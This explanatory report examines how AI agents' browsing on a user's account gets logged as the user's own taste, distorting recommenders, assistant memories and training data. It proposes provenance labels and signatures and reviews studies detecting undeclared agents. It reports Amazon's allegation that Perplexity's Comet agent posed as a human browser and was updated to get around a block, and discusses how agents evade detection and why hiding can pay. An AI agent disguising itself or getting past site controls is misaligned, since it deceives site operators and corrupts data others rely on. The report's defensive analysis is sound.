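# When AI agents' actions become data for recommenders and assistants

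## How everyday use becomes training data, and what agents change

Recommender systems are programs that choose which products, videos or articles to show a person. AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, answer requests in ordinary language. Companies improve both partly by logging what people click, buy, keep and correct, and adjusting the systems to fit. AI agents now do some of that clicking and buying. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or editing, on behalf of a person, called its principal. The agent's actions can end up in the same logs as the principal's own, where they look like evidence of what the principal wants.

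Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to find a tent for a colleague. Acting as an agent, the assistant opens a browser, uses Ruth's account at a large online shop, goes through forty product pages and sends her a shortlist, which she forwards to the colleague. The next morning, the shop's home page offers her sleeping bags. The assistant has also saved a note that she is interested in camping, and when she asks it for ideas for a long weekend, it suggests campsites, although she hates camping. Every entry in the shop's log is accurate, but the mistake arises in personalization, the practice of adapting a system's output to one person using a stored profile, history or memory.

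### From clicks to predictions

A usage signal is any logged action that a system learns from, such as a click, a purchase, an accepted edit or a complaint. Users state a preference directly when they give a five-star rating, but with most signals designers have to infer the preference from behavior. Researchers call the result implicit feedback. It is plentiful and easy to collect, but it relies on the assumption that a human consciously chose each click or minute spent on a page, as Shashwat Jain, a software engineer at Amazon, explained in a guest essay for VentureBeat.

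That was never quite true, because people click by accident and buy presents for relatives whose tastes they don't share. But limited patience keeps such errors small. Few people would open forty tent pages as a favor to a colleague, while an agent has no such limit. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, if a price-comparison agent views one listing 40 times in an hour, standard web analytics show the same thing as 40 human visits. Jain gives the example of a retail team that sees product views and "add to cart" actions climb and would normally buy more stock, when part of the rise comes from agents checking prices.

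Collaborative filtering is the classic way to turn such signals into recommendations. In its pure form, it uses only records of who interacted with what, not information about the products themselves. It assumes that if two people's histories overlap, their future activity will too. For example, a shop might have three customers and four kinds of product. The numbers below are page views, and Ruth's entry for tents shows the count before and after her agent's errand.

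| | Tents | Sleeping bags | Desk lamps | Teapots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0, then 40 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Priya | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A simple version of the method picks something new for Ruth by comparing her row with the other two. A common measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two rows item by item, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the rows' lengths. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Before the errand, Ruth's similarity to Priya is 1/(1 × √2), or 0.71, and her similarity to Tom is 0. The system then scores each product Ruth hasn't seen by adding up the other customers' views of it, weighted by their similarity to her. Teapots get 0.71 and sleeping bags get 0, so the system shows Ruth a teapot.

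After the errand, her row has a length of about 40.01. Her similarity to Tom rises to 40/(40.01 × √2), or 0.71, and her similarity to Priya falls to 0.02, so sleeping bags now score higher than teapots. The shop could give repeated views less weight. If it counted all forty as one view, the two products would tie at 0.5, but with any weight above one view, sleeping bags would still rank first.

Tom's page changes too, even though he has never used an agent. Before, he had nothing in common with any other customer. Now Ruth is his nearest neighbor, and the only item in her row that he hasn't seen is a desk lamp, so the shop offers him desk lamps. Real systems use models trained on millions of rows instead of this arithmetic, but a false entry can spread in the same way, from one customer to others with similar records.

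Clicks also depend on an item's position on the page, which a click model can correct for. In a simple click model, the chance of a click is the chance that the shopper looks at that position times the chance that the item appeals once seen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of shoppers look at the top result and 20% get as far as the tenth. If 9% click the top result and 6% click the tenth, the tenth is the more attractive item, because it appeals to 30% of the shoppers who see it (0.06/0.20) and the top one appeals to only 10% (0.09/0.90). A recommender that uses this correction in training counts each click in tenth place as five, to make up for the four in five shoppers who never got there. This overcounts clicks from an agent that reads the whole list, since the agent looked at every position and its click in tenth place should count only once.

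Operators repeatedly retrain their models, which means fitting them again on newer logs that include everything collected since the last round. The new model determines what people see next, and so what they can click. Those clicks are logged for the next retraining, which creates a feedback loop.

### Where an agent's action ends up

An agent's action can return as data by three routes, and a different party usually holds the data on each.

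On the platform route, the shop holds the log, and its recommender learns from the agent's visit. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (Sun, 2026) describes how that log changes. The traditional log is U × I, a set of users crossed with a set of items. Once agents shop as well, it becomes (U ∪ A) × I, where A is the set of agents. This mixed log holds both human and agent actions. Sun's notation represents agents separately from users, but the shop's log doesn't separate Ruth's agent from Ruth, because the agent used her account and the shop recorded its forty views in her row.

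Sun also notes that a log records what someone interacted with but not why. The platform sees only part of the person's life, while the agent can compare shops and has access to the person's goal. In Ruth's case the explanation, a colleague's trip, is in a conversation that the shop never sees. An agent could pass some of it on. Sun expects agents that connect through a programming interface to state an explicit goal, such as a price ceiling and a minimum battery life. A stated goal of "two-person tent under $200" would not have helped Ruth's shop much unless it also mentioned the colleague. An agent that uses the ordinary web page leaves little besides page views. Using the web page still seems more common, at least for orders. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a fraud-prevention company's running count of agent purchases, found that 20% of agents' orders on its network went through a commerce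 protocol in the week of November 23.

The memory route involves the assistant, whose provider normally holds the stored memory. This memory is usually text, a set of notes or a profile that the software adds to later conversations without changing the underlying model. Here the assistant had the reason for the errand, because Ruth gave it in her request. The error occurs when the software condenses the conversation into a note that keeps "researched tents" but drops "for a colleague". The agent's wide view, which Sun points out, is also a risk, because an assistant that serves Ruth on every site can apply a wrong idea of her on all of them, so the error can spread further than the shop's mistake. However, she can often read the note and delete it, which is more than most shops allow with a recommender's profile of a customer.

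On the weights route, a developer trains a model on the record, adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the model. Recommenders have weights too, but the relevant case here is a general assistant whose developer trains the next version on collected conversations and agent sessions. The developer holds that data, and the result reaches everyone who uses the model. Some of the training may use a reward, a score for each output based on what the user does with it. A coding assistant might earn 1 when the user keeps its suggestion and 0 when the user deletes it. If the user is a second agent that accepts anything that passes the tests, the reward measures what that agent accepts, and training pushes the assistant to produce more of it.

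One errand can produce data through all three routes at once. The shop logs the forty views, the assistant saves its note, and the provider may keep the session for training. Deleting the note does not change the shop's log.

### Behavior laundering

This report uses "behavior laundering" as a working term, not necessarily a standard one, for the process by which an agent's or attacker's action loses its origin and is then treated as a person's free choice. If the shop's log marks the forty views as an agent's and the recommender excludes them, nothing has gone wrong. If the log doesn't record that the views came from an agent, the damage is only potential until the recommender counts them toward Ruth's taste, which completes the laundering.

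Usually no crime is involved, though the word suggests one. Ruth authorized the errand, the agent did as she asked, and the shop recorded it accurately. The action's origin was lost innocently, because the shop's log had no provenance label, which is a field for recording whether a person, an agent or an unknown party took the action. A seller might instead disguise the origin deliberately, by running agents that pose as ordinary shoppers to push a product up the rankings. This is a form of data poisoning, which means planting data where a model will learn from it in order to change the model's behavior.

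The log alone may not show whether laundering was innocent or deliberate, because the two can leave identical rows. In 2025, agents began to browse, log in and buy for real shoppers in ways that are mechanically indistinguishable from automated attacks, according to PPC Land's *AI agents are now buying things and fraud looks identical*. Although forty tent views shift Ruth's row equally far whoever caused them, the remedy depends on the cause. Labeling the agent's activity fixes the innocent case if the agent's maker cooperates, but someone who profits from the confusion won't cooperate.

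### How much agents do, and who is counting

The bot traffic figures in headlines cover much more than agents like Ruth's. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, attributed 57.5% of webpage requests to bots in June 2026, and that the French security group Thales put the bot share at 53%. Many of these bots are crawlers, which collect pages in bulk for a search index or a training set. Among the crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, 52% of requests in June were for AI training, according to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on*. A crawler may inflate a product's view count, but it isn't acting for a person whose taste the shop could misjudge.

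Even the label "AI agent" needs checking, because it can include crawlers. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company DataDome counted nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests on its network in the third quarter of 2026, and that two of Meta's crawlers made almost half of them. Agentic browsers, which are browsers operated by an AI system, are closer to Ruth's case. They made 58.2 million requests in September, or about 0.7% of that month's "AI agent" requests if September held a third of the quarter's total.

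Agent traffic is growing very fast, though. HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, publishes a monthly count of agent requests to the sites it protects. Its October 2026 total was 2.6 times September's and roughly eight times August's (Rijo, 2026, *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town*). Much of the increase came from Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States on September 8 and that made 59% of October's agent requests. HUMAN's figures imply that agent requests roughly tripled from August to September. DataDome's count for agentic browsers more than quadrupled over the same period.

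The vendors agree on the direction, but their numbers differ. DataDome attributed 33% of agentic browser requests in September to Muse, though it detected Muse only in the last nine days of the month. An early figure from HUMAN, a daily average over an unstated period, was 72%. Each company sees only its own customers' sites and uses its own definition of an agent. Osmonbekov also notes that agentic browsers that imitate human behavior routinely get past traditional filters, and any agent a vendor fails to detect is counted as human.

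For a recommender, what agents do on a site matters more than their share of traffic. HUMAN Security sorts agent requests by the type of page they reach. *Examining AI Agent Traffic* (Edwards, 2025) gives an early breakdown, and *State of Agentic Traffic* (HUMAN Security, 2026) and press reports on the same series update it.

| Period | Product and search pages | Checkout and payment | Reported by |
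|---|---|---|---|
| January to August 2025 | 87% (product pages only) | 2.2% | Edwards |
| May 2026 | 76.4% | 2.4% | PPC Land |
| August 2026 | 80% | 2.1% | HUMAN Security |
| October 2026 | 85% | 1.9% | Rijo |

In October, agents sent about 45 requests to product and search pages for every one to checkout. Checkout requests roughly doubled that month, but browsing grew faster, so checkout's share shrank. These are requests rather than orders, and one purchase can take several requests. HUMAN also says it categorizes requests by the page an agent reached, not by what its operator intended. The split still suggests that agents mainly add views to a shop's data, and views are the most plentiful kind of implicit feedback and among the weakest. The tent errand fits this pattern, since it left forty page views and no purchase on Ruth's account.

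Agents visit media sites as well as shops. Media sites received 36.2% of the agent requests that HUMAN Security saw in August, against 46% for e-commerce. Sun argues that people will mostly keep watching, listening and reading for themselves, since the value of a film lies in seeing it, and that agents will matter mainly where the outcome is a purchase or booking. That may be right about what people want to delegate, but an agent that reads twenty articles to answer one question still leaves twenty article views, which a news recommender can misread as easily as a shop misreads views of tents.

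Companies that observe a site's traffic from outside can miss what an action meant. Akamai, which delivers web content for other companies, found AI crawlers sending many POST requests, which submit data to a site rather than only fetching a page. E-commerce sites received 44.8% of these requests. *Somewhere in your traffic logs, a bot is doing more than looking* (Zorz, 2026) notes that Akamai did not say which actions the requests performed. A POST request might add an item to a cart or only run a search, and the shop is better placed to know which.

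Completed purchases by agents are still rare. Ndidi Oteh, chief executive of Accenture's marketing arm, Accenture Song, said that agents made less than 1% of US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026 and that their share could reach 10% next year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*). Forter, which counts only orders that an agent completes from finding the product to paying for it, saw 197 times as many on its merchants' sites from November 26 to 30 as in the 2025 peak season. Both figures can be true because the 2025 base was tiny. Forter's average agent order this season was $218, against $98 for direct purchases, so a recommender that weights purchases by value would give the average agent order more than twice the influence of the average direct purchase.

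## Recording whether the person or the agent acted

The shop credited Ruth with forty tent views because its log had no field for who made them. The first safeguard is to log, at the time of each action, whether the person or the agent took it. This is easy to do then because the software that carries out a click can detect whether the instruction came from a mouse or a model. Without that record, an analyst who later wants to separate Ruth's views from her agent's has to guess from their timing.

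### A minimal event record

A shop's log entry already records the item and the action, such as a page view of tent 19. Six more fields are enough to record whether the person or the agent acted, and most shops already log two of them, the account and the time. Here are the six fields for one of the forty views.

| Field | Entry | Who can vouch for it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Ruth's shop account | The shop, from the login |
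| Actor | Agent | The agent's software |
| Agent's operator | The company behind Ruth's assistant | The operator, with a signature |
| Task | Errand 118: shortlist of tents for a colleague | The agent's software |
| Approved by | Ruth, for the errand as a whole | The agent's software |
| Time | November 12, 2026, 14:02:07 | The shop, from its clock |

The actor field is the provenance label. If it has no "unknown" value, a shop will label every undeclared agent as a person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make 600 of a shop's 1,000 tent views and agents make 400, and that a fifth of the agents' views are declared. The shop labels those 80 views "agent". If it labels the other 920 "person", 320 of them are wrong, or 35%. Treating all 1,000 views as people's would have been wrong for 40% of them, so the "person" label is only slightly more accurate than having no labels, though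 it looks trustworthy.

The task field contains an errand number and a description. The number links the forty views, so a recommender can count them as one errand or exclude them all. The description gives the reason for the errand, which Ruth's shop lacked, but many people would not want a shop to store why they are shopping. The shop needs only the number to group or exclude the views, so the assistant, which already has the reason, can store the description instead.

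A person can approve a whole task or a single step within it. Ruth approved a search for tents but not the view of tent 19. Chrome's auto browse, a feature in which Google's Gemini model operates the browser, has both levels of approval. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the user first reviews a plan and starts the task, and Gemini is then meant to ask again before certain steps, such as submitting a form or sending a message. An "approved by" field that holds only a name would not show which level the person approved, so the entry should also record what they approved.

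Some products already record this. For agents that operate a screen with a pointer and keyboard, Microsoft offers a log of the original instruction, the number of times the agent turned to a human, and each action's type, time, screenshot and the user context in which it ran. *Computer History Agent Integration*, the documentation for Cua's smaller product for operating computers, describes separate event types for the start of an agent-mediated action and its validated outcome. A user's own controls, such as pausing the recording, have a different type. However, both logs are kept on the agent's side, and the shop doesn't have them.

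### Separate accounts and marked histories

Designers have tried three ways to separate records of the agent's actions from records of the person's on the user's own machine. They have given the agent its own account, marked its entries in a shared history, or left its entries out of the history.

In Windows, Microsoft separates an agent's actions from a person's by giving each agent its own account. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) sets the goal that an agent's actions be "observable and distinguishable from those taken by a user", and adds that Windows should be able to verify them with a tamper-evident log. Each agent also gets a contained workspace, where it can click and type while the person does something else. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that whatever the agent does there runs under the agent's account, not the account of the person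 who logged on. The separation is thorough enough that, because of a known bug, a user who tries to shut down the computer may get the warning "Someone else is still using this PC."

In this design, the operating system identifies the actor, so nobody has to trust the agent to label itself. But as of December 2025 it was an experimental preview, off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on. It also works only on the PC. If the agent opens a browser in its own Windows account and signs in to the shop as Ruth, Windows records that the agent acted, but the shop adds another forty views to Ruth's row.

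Chrome lists the sites Gemini visits during auto browse in the user's ordinary history, with an icon beside them, according to Google. Ruth could scroll through yesterday's history and see which pages she never opened. The icon marks visits to sites, and Google does not describe a similar mark for single clicks. The shop can't see the icon. Auto browse has access to sites where the user is already signed in, so the shop receives Ruth's usual login with the agent's requests.

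The record of a single errand can also be split between two places. Gemini Spark, a Google agent that can use auto browse, works either in the user's local browser or in a remote one that Google runs, and it may switch to the remote browser if the user closes the laptop halfway through. Google stores the browsing data from the two separately. An auditor who checks only the local history could find the first twelve tents and miss the other twenty-eight.

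OpenAI's Atlas browser took the third course. When it came out in October 2025, the developer Simon Willison quoted the help page for its agent mode in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*. Pages that ChatGPT visited in that mode stayed out of the browsing history, and the agent could neither read nor write ChatGPT's memories. This default protects personalization well, because an entry that isn't saved can't distort it later. It would have stopped the agent from noting an interest in camping while it browsed, but ChatGPT might still have saved a note from Ruth's own request in the chat. It also makes the agent harder to check up on, since the browsing history is the obvious place to look. Atlas didn't help the shop tell the agent from a person, either. Willison found that its user-agent string, the text that identifies a browser to websites, was identical to Chrome's.

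OpenAI has retired Atlas, as its *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms. The release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* gave August 9, 2026, as the date it would stop working. OpenAI has also withdrawn the ChatGPT agent, which used its own virtual browser. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a company's compliance log included the conversation in which an employee assigned a task, but not the agent's individual actions. This gap matters to auditors. For example, an employer could see that someone had asked for tents, but not that the agent had opened forty pages.

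Atlas's successor is ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* invites users to let ChatGPT work in their regular Chrome browser, including on sites where they are already signed in. It does not repeat Atlas's rules on history or memories. Users can instead choose the browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app, which keeps the agent's activity out of their Chrome profile. Still, for anyone trying to keep records of the person's actions separate from the agent's, moving from a dedicated browser to the person's own is a step backward.

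### Memories built from clicks and typing

Whether the person or the agent acted matters more when the assistant learns from everything that happens on the computer. Computer History, which OpenAI launched for the Mac on August 13, 2026, does this for users who opt in. It records clicks, typed text and switches between apps through the macOS accessibility features that let screen readers work. *Dear diary*, an account of the feature by the security company Kaspersky, cites a forensic test in which two hours of normal use produced about 3,500 events. The ChatGPT app periodically uses an AI model to condense the events into short text files, which the app can draw on in later conversations.

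Help Net Security's *ChatGPT's new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity* reports that the raw events last 48 hours at most, while the summaries stay until the user deletes them. If a summary records the agent's action as the person's, the evidence that could correct it is gone within two days.

The summaries do attribute actions to someone. MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History* reprints one that covers ten minutes of the reviewer's work on his article. It describes what "the user" wrote, consulted and opened, all of which the reviewer had done himself. Later he asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to send the draft to a colleague, and Codex operated the Mac to find the file and drop it into a message thread. He doesn't report whether the next summary recorded that "the user" had sent it.

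OpenAI's published descriptions don't make clear how Computer History treats the agent's own actions. In the release notes and in the documentation that Help Net Security quotes, OpenAI lists screenshots, screen recordings, audio and private browsing as things Computer History leaves out, but doesn't list the agent's use of the computer. OpenAI's guide to using the computer and browser introduces Computer History a few paragraphs after explaining how ChatGPT clicks and types, but doesn't connect the two. *Chronicle*, OpenAI's documentation for an earlier version that worked from screen captures, doesn't explain what happens when the activity on the screen is the agent's.

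The software may well filter out the agent's actions without OpenAI having mentioned it. There is some reason to doubt this, because on a Mac, ChatGPT needs the Accessibility permission to operate desktop apps, and Computer History also collects its events through the accessibility features. The user's controls don't help much, because they select by app and website, not by who acted. Ruth and her agent both use Chrome, so if she excludes it, she loses her own history along with the agent's.

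Anyone with a Mac and a subscription could test in about 15 minutes whether Computer History separates the user's actions from ChatGPT's. The tester would turn on Computer History, ask ChatGPT to open several pages on a subject they have never looked up, such as tents, and leave the keyboard alone until the next summary, which should appear within about ten minutes. If the summary describes the user as comparing tents, the feature does not separate the two kinds of action. The test needs one run for desktop apps and another for Chrome, where ChatGPT uses a browser extension whose actions might be recorded differently. Both runs would need repeating after updates.

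An error in a summary can spread beyond the Mac. Kaspersky writes that once ChatGPT pulls a summary into a conversation, OpenAI stores it under the same rules as the rest of the chat. For Chronicle, OpenAI stated that memory contents used this way could help improve its models if the user's settings allowed it. In that case, a mistake in memory can also affect a model's weights.

### How an agent signs its requests

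A website can't inspect the visitor's computer, so it needs the agent to identify itself. The old method is the user-agent string, but as Atlas showed, a program can send any string. A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. In 2024, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a general signing method called HTTP Message Signatures. Web Bot Auth, a draft by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, applies that method to bots and agents.

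The operator starts by generating a pair of keys, a private one (*sk*) that it keeps secret and a public one (*pk*) that it publishes at a standard location on its own website. When Ruth's agent asks the shop for a page, the operator's software assembles a short text, *m*. It contains the shop's host name, the address of the operator's key directory, the time of signing, an expiry time, an identifier for the key, and a tag that marks the purpose as Web Bot Auth. The software computes a signature

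*s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*)

and sends it with the request, in headers that also list what the signature covers and where to find the public key. The shop, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, fetches *pk*, rebuilds *m* from the request it received, and checks that Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) holds and that the signature has not expired. Without *sk*, nobody can feasibly produce an *s* that passes. The shop can now write the operator's name into the event record with some confidence.

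The signature proves only that someone with the operator's private key recently signed a request for this host. It doesn't show that Ruth sent the agent, what she asked for, or whether she approved anything, so the task and approval fields still depend on the operator reporting them truthfully. It also doesn't show that a language model chose the page, because an operator can sign an ordinary script's requests too. The basic version covers the host name but not the page, so someone who copied a signature could attach it to a different request to the same shop until it expired. A site can guard against that by requiring a one-time number in *m* and refusing repeats. A missing signature isn't evidence that a person made the request, so the record needs an "unknown" value.

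The name in the signature may also not show whose agent is visiting. When Cloudflare introduced a category for signed agents in August 2025, the first group included ChatGPT agent and Goose, an agent from the payments company Block. It also included Browserbase and Anchor Browser, which rent out browsers for other companies' agents. Signatures from these two identify the browser provider, so a shop that wants to know whose agent is visiting would also need the name of the company using the browser.

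More of the companies that carry and check traffic have adopted signatures. Amazon's cloud division added signing to its hosted browser for agents in late 2025, and Visa built its Trusted Agent Protocol, a scheme for recognizing shopping agents, on the same signatures. But this support doesn't show what share of traffic is signed, and OpenAI has since shut down ChatGPT agent, one of the best-known signers. OpenAI's guide to the replacement covers Chrome permissions in some detail but doesn't mention signatures.

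Signing is also harder in users' own browsers, where agents are now moving. With a remote browser, the operator keeps the private key on its own servers. An agent in Ruth's Chrome runs on her computer, and if the operator ships a shared key with the software, a determined user can extract it and sign anything. The operator could route each request through its servers for a signature or give each installation its own key, but both add cost, and the first sends more of Ruth's browsing through the operator. For purchases, an agent can also declare itself by ordering through a commerce protocol, but most page views happen outside these protocols.

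### Sessions that change hands

A person and an agent can both act during the same visit. *Agentic Browsing Breaks Sessions*, by Snowplow, which sells web analytics, describes a person who arrives on a landing page, hands over to an agent with an instruction such as "book me a flight", and returns when the task is done. Neither "human" nor "bot" is a correct label for that whole session.

Suppose that Ruth's colleague had asked her to order the tent as well, and that she stepped in near the end.

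| Time | Action | Actor | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 to 14:09 | Forty tent page views | Agent | Ruth, for the errand |
| 14:10 | Puts a two-person tent in the cart and opens the cart page | Agent | Ruth, for the errand |
| 14:12 | Control passes to Ruth | | |
| 14:14 | Swaps it for a three-person tent | Person | Ruth |
| 14:16 | Pays | Person | Ruth |

If the shop labels the whole session "agent", it discards the swap, the one choice Ruth made herself. If it labels the session "person", it again attributes the forty views to her. Labeling each action avoids both mistakes. The handover should have its own row because many recommenders treat time spent on a page as a sign of interest. The cart page was open for four minutes before the swap, but Ruth was in control for only two of them.

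The payment row is hard to interpret. A person made the payment, and on its own it looks like the best evidence in the log, but an agent had narrowed forty tents to one before Ruth saw the cart. This pattern is likely to be common because agent designers want a person to handle the checkout. Google, for example, says Gemini may ask the user to take over when finalizing a transaction. The errand number at least lets an analyst find what the agent viewed before the payment.

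The agent's software has a clear marker for when control switches between the user and the agent. In Chrome, the user presses one button to take over a task and another to give it back. OpenAI's retired ChatGPT agent took no screenshots while the user controlled its browser, to protect passwords, so a gap in the screenshots coincided with the user's turn. The record is less certain in Windows, because Microsoft lets users take over inside the agent's workspace but doesn't specify whether clicks made then count as the agent's. If those clicks run under the agent's account, the log attributes the user's actions to the agent, which is the opposite of the error in the shop's log.

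The shop sees none of these buttons. Snowplow suggests inferring handovers from mouse movement, scrolling and the speed of page views, but this kind of behavioral detection is still a guess. Signatures could be more accurate, since each request carries its own. If the software signed only the agent's requests and not Ruth's, the shop could locate the switch to within one request. But an operator that signs everything leaving a remote browser will sign Ruth's requests too, and her swap will arrive labeled as the agent's.

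### Amazon v. Perplexity and the price of honesty

All of this assumes that the agent's operator wants the website to know an agent is acting. Amazon has accused one operator, the AI search company Perplexity, of hiding it. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop inside a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued in federal court in California in November 2025, under the federal computer fraud statute and a similar state law. It alleged that Comet's agent posed as a person using Chrome, and that when Amazon set up a technical block in August, Perplexity released an update within a day to get around it. Amazon also complained about the effect on its records, because it has to find and filter out ad traffic from agents before it bills advertisers.

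Perplexity answered that the agent works for the customer, uses the customer's login with permission, and should have the same rights as the customer. It accused Amazon of wanting shoppers to see more ads. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon at the preliminary stage and ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of the password-protected parts of the store. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused her order about a week later. Neither decision was a final ruling.

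Her reasoning matters for the design of labels because it depended on whether Amazon had authorized the access. Identifying itself in every request would not have helped Comet if Amazon still refused it entry. The serious objection to everything above is that declaring an agent is against the operator's interest, and often the customer's, if the agent is then blocked or shown a higher price. Declared agents would then disappear from the log, leaving only those that a provenance label can't catch.

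A rough calculation with invented numbers shows when that happens. Suppose a completed errand is worth 1 to the operator. A shop admits 60% of declared agents, so declaring is worth 0.6. It catches 20% of hidden agents, and an operator who is caught loses a further 0.5 through blocked accounts and legal trouble. Hiding is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.7, so the operator hides the agent. Declaring would be the better choice if the shop admitted 75% of declared agents, or if it still admitted 60% but caught 30% of hidden ones, which would reduce the value of hiding to 0.55. A surcharge can have the same effect as a block. If the shop admits every declared agent but charges enough extra to remove 35% of the errand's value, declaring is worth 0.65, less than the original 0.7 for hiding. A shop can admit more declared agents by changing a setting, but to catch more hidden ones it has to outdo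 people who are trying to avoid detection.

To keep its data clean, the shop needs the label only to decide what its recommender learns from. It can still serve declared agents the same page at the same price as people. Shops do have legitimate reasons to limit agents, including server load and fraud, and Amazon would add advertising. But if several departments use the label, the pricing team can read it as easily as the recommendation team. A promise not to use it for pricing would be more credible if outsiders could check it, and an auditor can do so by sending matched requests for the same tents, half of them signed and half not, and comparing the prices.

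## Detecting agents that do not identify themselves

Labels and signatures cover only agents whose operators want websites to recognize them. For the others, a shop has to work out from the visit itself whether a person or a program was acting, rather than trust what the visitor claims to be. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that attackers trying stolen passwords at one marketplace disguised 414,210 visits as an AI agent's, and that a real agent presented itself as a desktop browser.

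### Why agents are harder to spot than older bots

The simplest bots download a page's code without running its scripts, so any test that requires running a script will catch them. More capable bots drive a real browser through a framework such as Selenium or Playwright. These frameworks normally leave a flag that a page's scripts can read. Bots that follow a fixed program also tend to get stuck when a site shows them something unexpected. A browsing agent also uses a real browser, but it can interpret a page it has never seen and decide what to do next. Some agents can solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from machines.

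Detection also depends on where the agent runs. An agent in the cloud often connects from a data center, which few shoppers do. An agent in Ruth's own Chrome connects from her home, with her cookies and her login. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on test sites with various common defenses. Two that ran on the user's own machine, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defense with at least one of the models tried. One of Cloudflare's free tools let in even plain scrapers. The researchers, who were connecting from a university, found that it blocked only traffic from known data centers.

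### Five kinds of evidence

The first kind is the browser's properties, such as its screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores, which together form a browser fingerprint. Fingerprints work well for detecting cloud agents, which tend to run on identical machines. Fayolle and colleagues found that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent always had 13 cores and a 1280 × 960 screen. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, independently found the same values. But when an agent works in Ruth's browser, most of these properties are the same as when she uses it herself.

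People and agents are less likely to move the pointer in the same way. A person's pointer travels across the page in curves, while the agents in FP-Agent produced a single movement event at the spot they were about to click. But Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, recorded agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI moving the pointer from one click to the next.

Agents also type differently from people. In FP-Agent, people averaged 120 milliseconds between keystrokes, with a lot of variation. The agents that typed key by key averaged less than 10 milliseconds, and others pasted text or filled in a whole field at once.

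A fourth kind of evidence is the timing between events, because an agent usually has to wait while its model processes the page. Kang and colleagues found that OpenAI's agent sent requests in short bursts with long pauses between them. The last kind is the path through a site, including how the visitor scrolls. In FP-Agent, some agents jumped straight to the element they needed, probably because they could read the page's underlying code, while others scrolled down the page in steps.

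Human sessions can also show each of these signs, so detectors combine them using a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to sort new cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of agent sessions and 20% of human sessions include pasted text, and that 80% of agent sessions and 10% of human sessions have no continuous pointer movement. Pasting multiplies the odds of an agent by 3, and the missing movement multiplies them by 8. If the two signs are independent, seeing both multiplies the odds by 24. In a shop where agents account for 2% of sessions, the odds rise from 2:98 to 48:98, a 33% chance of an agent.

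In practice, signs are often not independent. Someone who navigates by keyboard and dictates text may show both signs for the same reason, and the calculation would wrongly count them as separate evidence. FP-Agent's classifier, XGBoost, can allow for such overlaps. It builds a series of small decision trees, each of which applies a few yes-or-no tests to a session and adjusts a score for every possible kind of visitor. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and the classifier picks the kind with the highest total score. However, it can learn to classify keyboard users as people only if its training data includes people who navigate by keyboard.

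### The FP-Agent study

Wang and colleagues built a website that recorded what visitors did, and set three tasks: booking a flight, shopping for keyboards and replying to a forum thread. They tested seven agents: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Atlas browser, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 visits. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, which gave 546 sessions.

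The researchers extracted 468 features from each session, 418 about the browser and 50 about behavior. They trained the classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the other 20%. It had to identify which agent was running, not just separate agents from people. In a harder test, they trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third.

The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is what share of the sessions given a label should have it, and recall is what share of the sessions that should have it were given it. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a perfect score is 1.

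| Features | All tasks in training | New task: forum | New task: shopping | New task: flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser (418) | 0.82 | not run | not run | not run |
| Behavior (50) | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Both (468) | 1.000 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Behavior alone was almost enough to identify the agent when the classifier had seen the task before, but it was much less reliable when the classifier hadn't. Mistaking one agent for another counts as an error here, so the drop may overstate the problem for a shop that only needs to know the visitor isn't a person.

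I would not rely on the browser features to detect an agent like Ruth's, even though adding them seems to solve the problem of new tasks. The agents that ran locally used the researchers' three computers, while the students used their own, so the classifier could have learned to recognize the computers instead of the agents. Wang and colleagues also warn that people and agents may share browser fingerprints in practice, though none did in their data.

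The perfect score also comes from a small sample. The test set, a fifth of the 546 human sessions, had about 109 sessions. A detector that wrongly flags 2.7% of human sessions would still have a 5% chance of making no mistakes on that many. The real uncertainty is larger because the sessions came from only 56 students, and the same student's visits could appear in both training and testing.

Other studies also report high accuracy, but they have limits. Kang and colleagues reached 100% accuracy from behavior, using 30 people and 30 runs of each of six agents. Fayolle and colleagues used browser properties instead of behavior, and their classifier was right 93% of the time, or 99.3% with network data added. They made their human visits on the same two computers that ran the local agents, which is closer to Ruth's situation. But with only two Linux machines, they could not show that their results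 would hold across millions of shoppers' computers.

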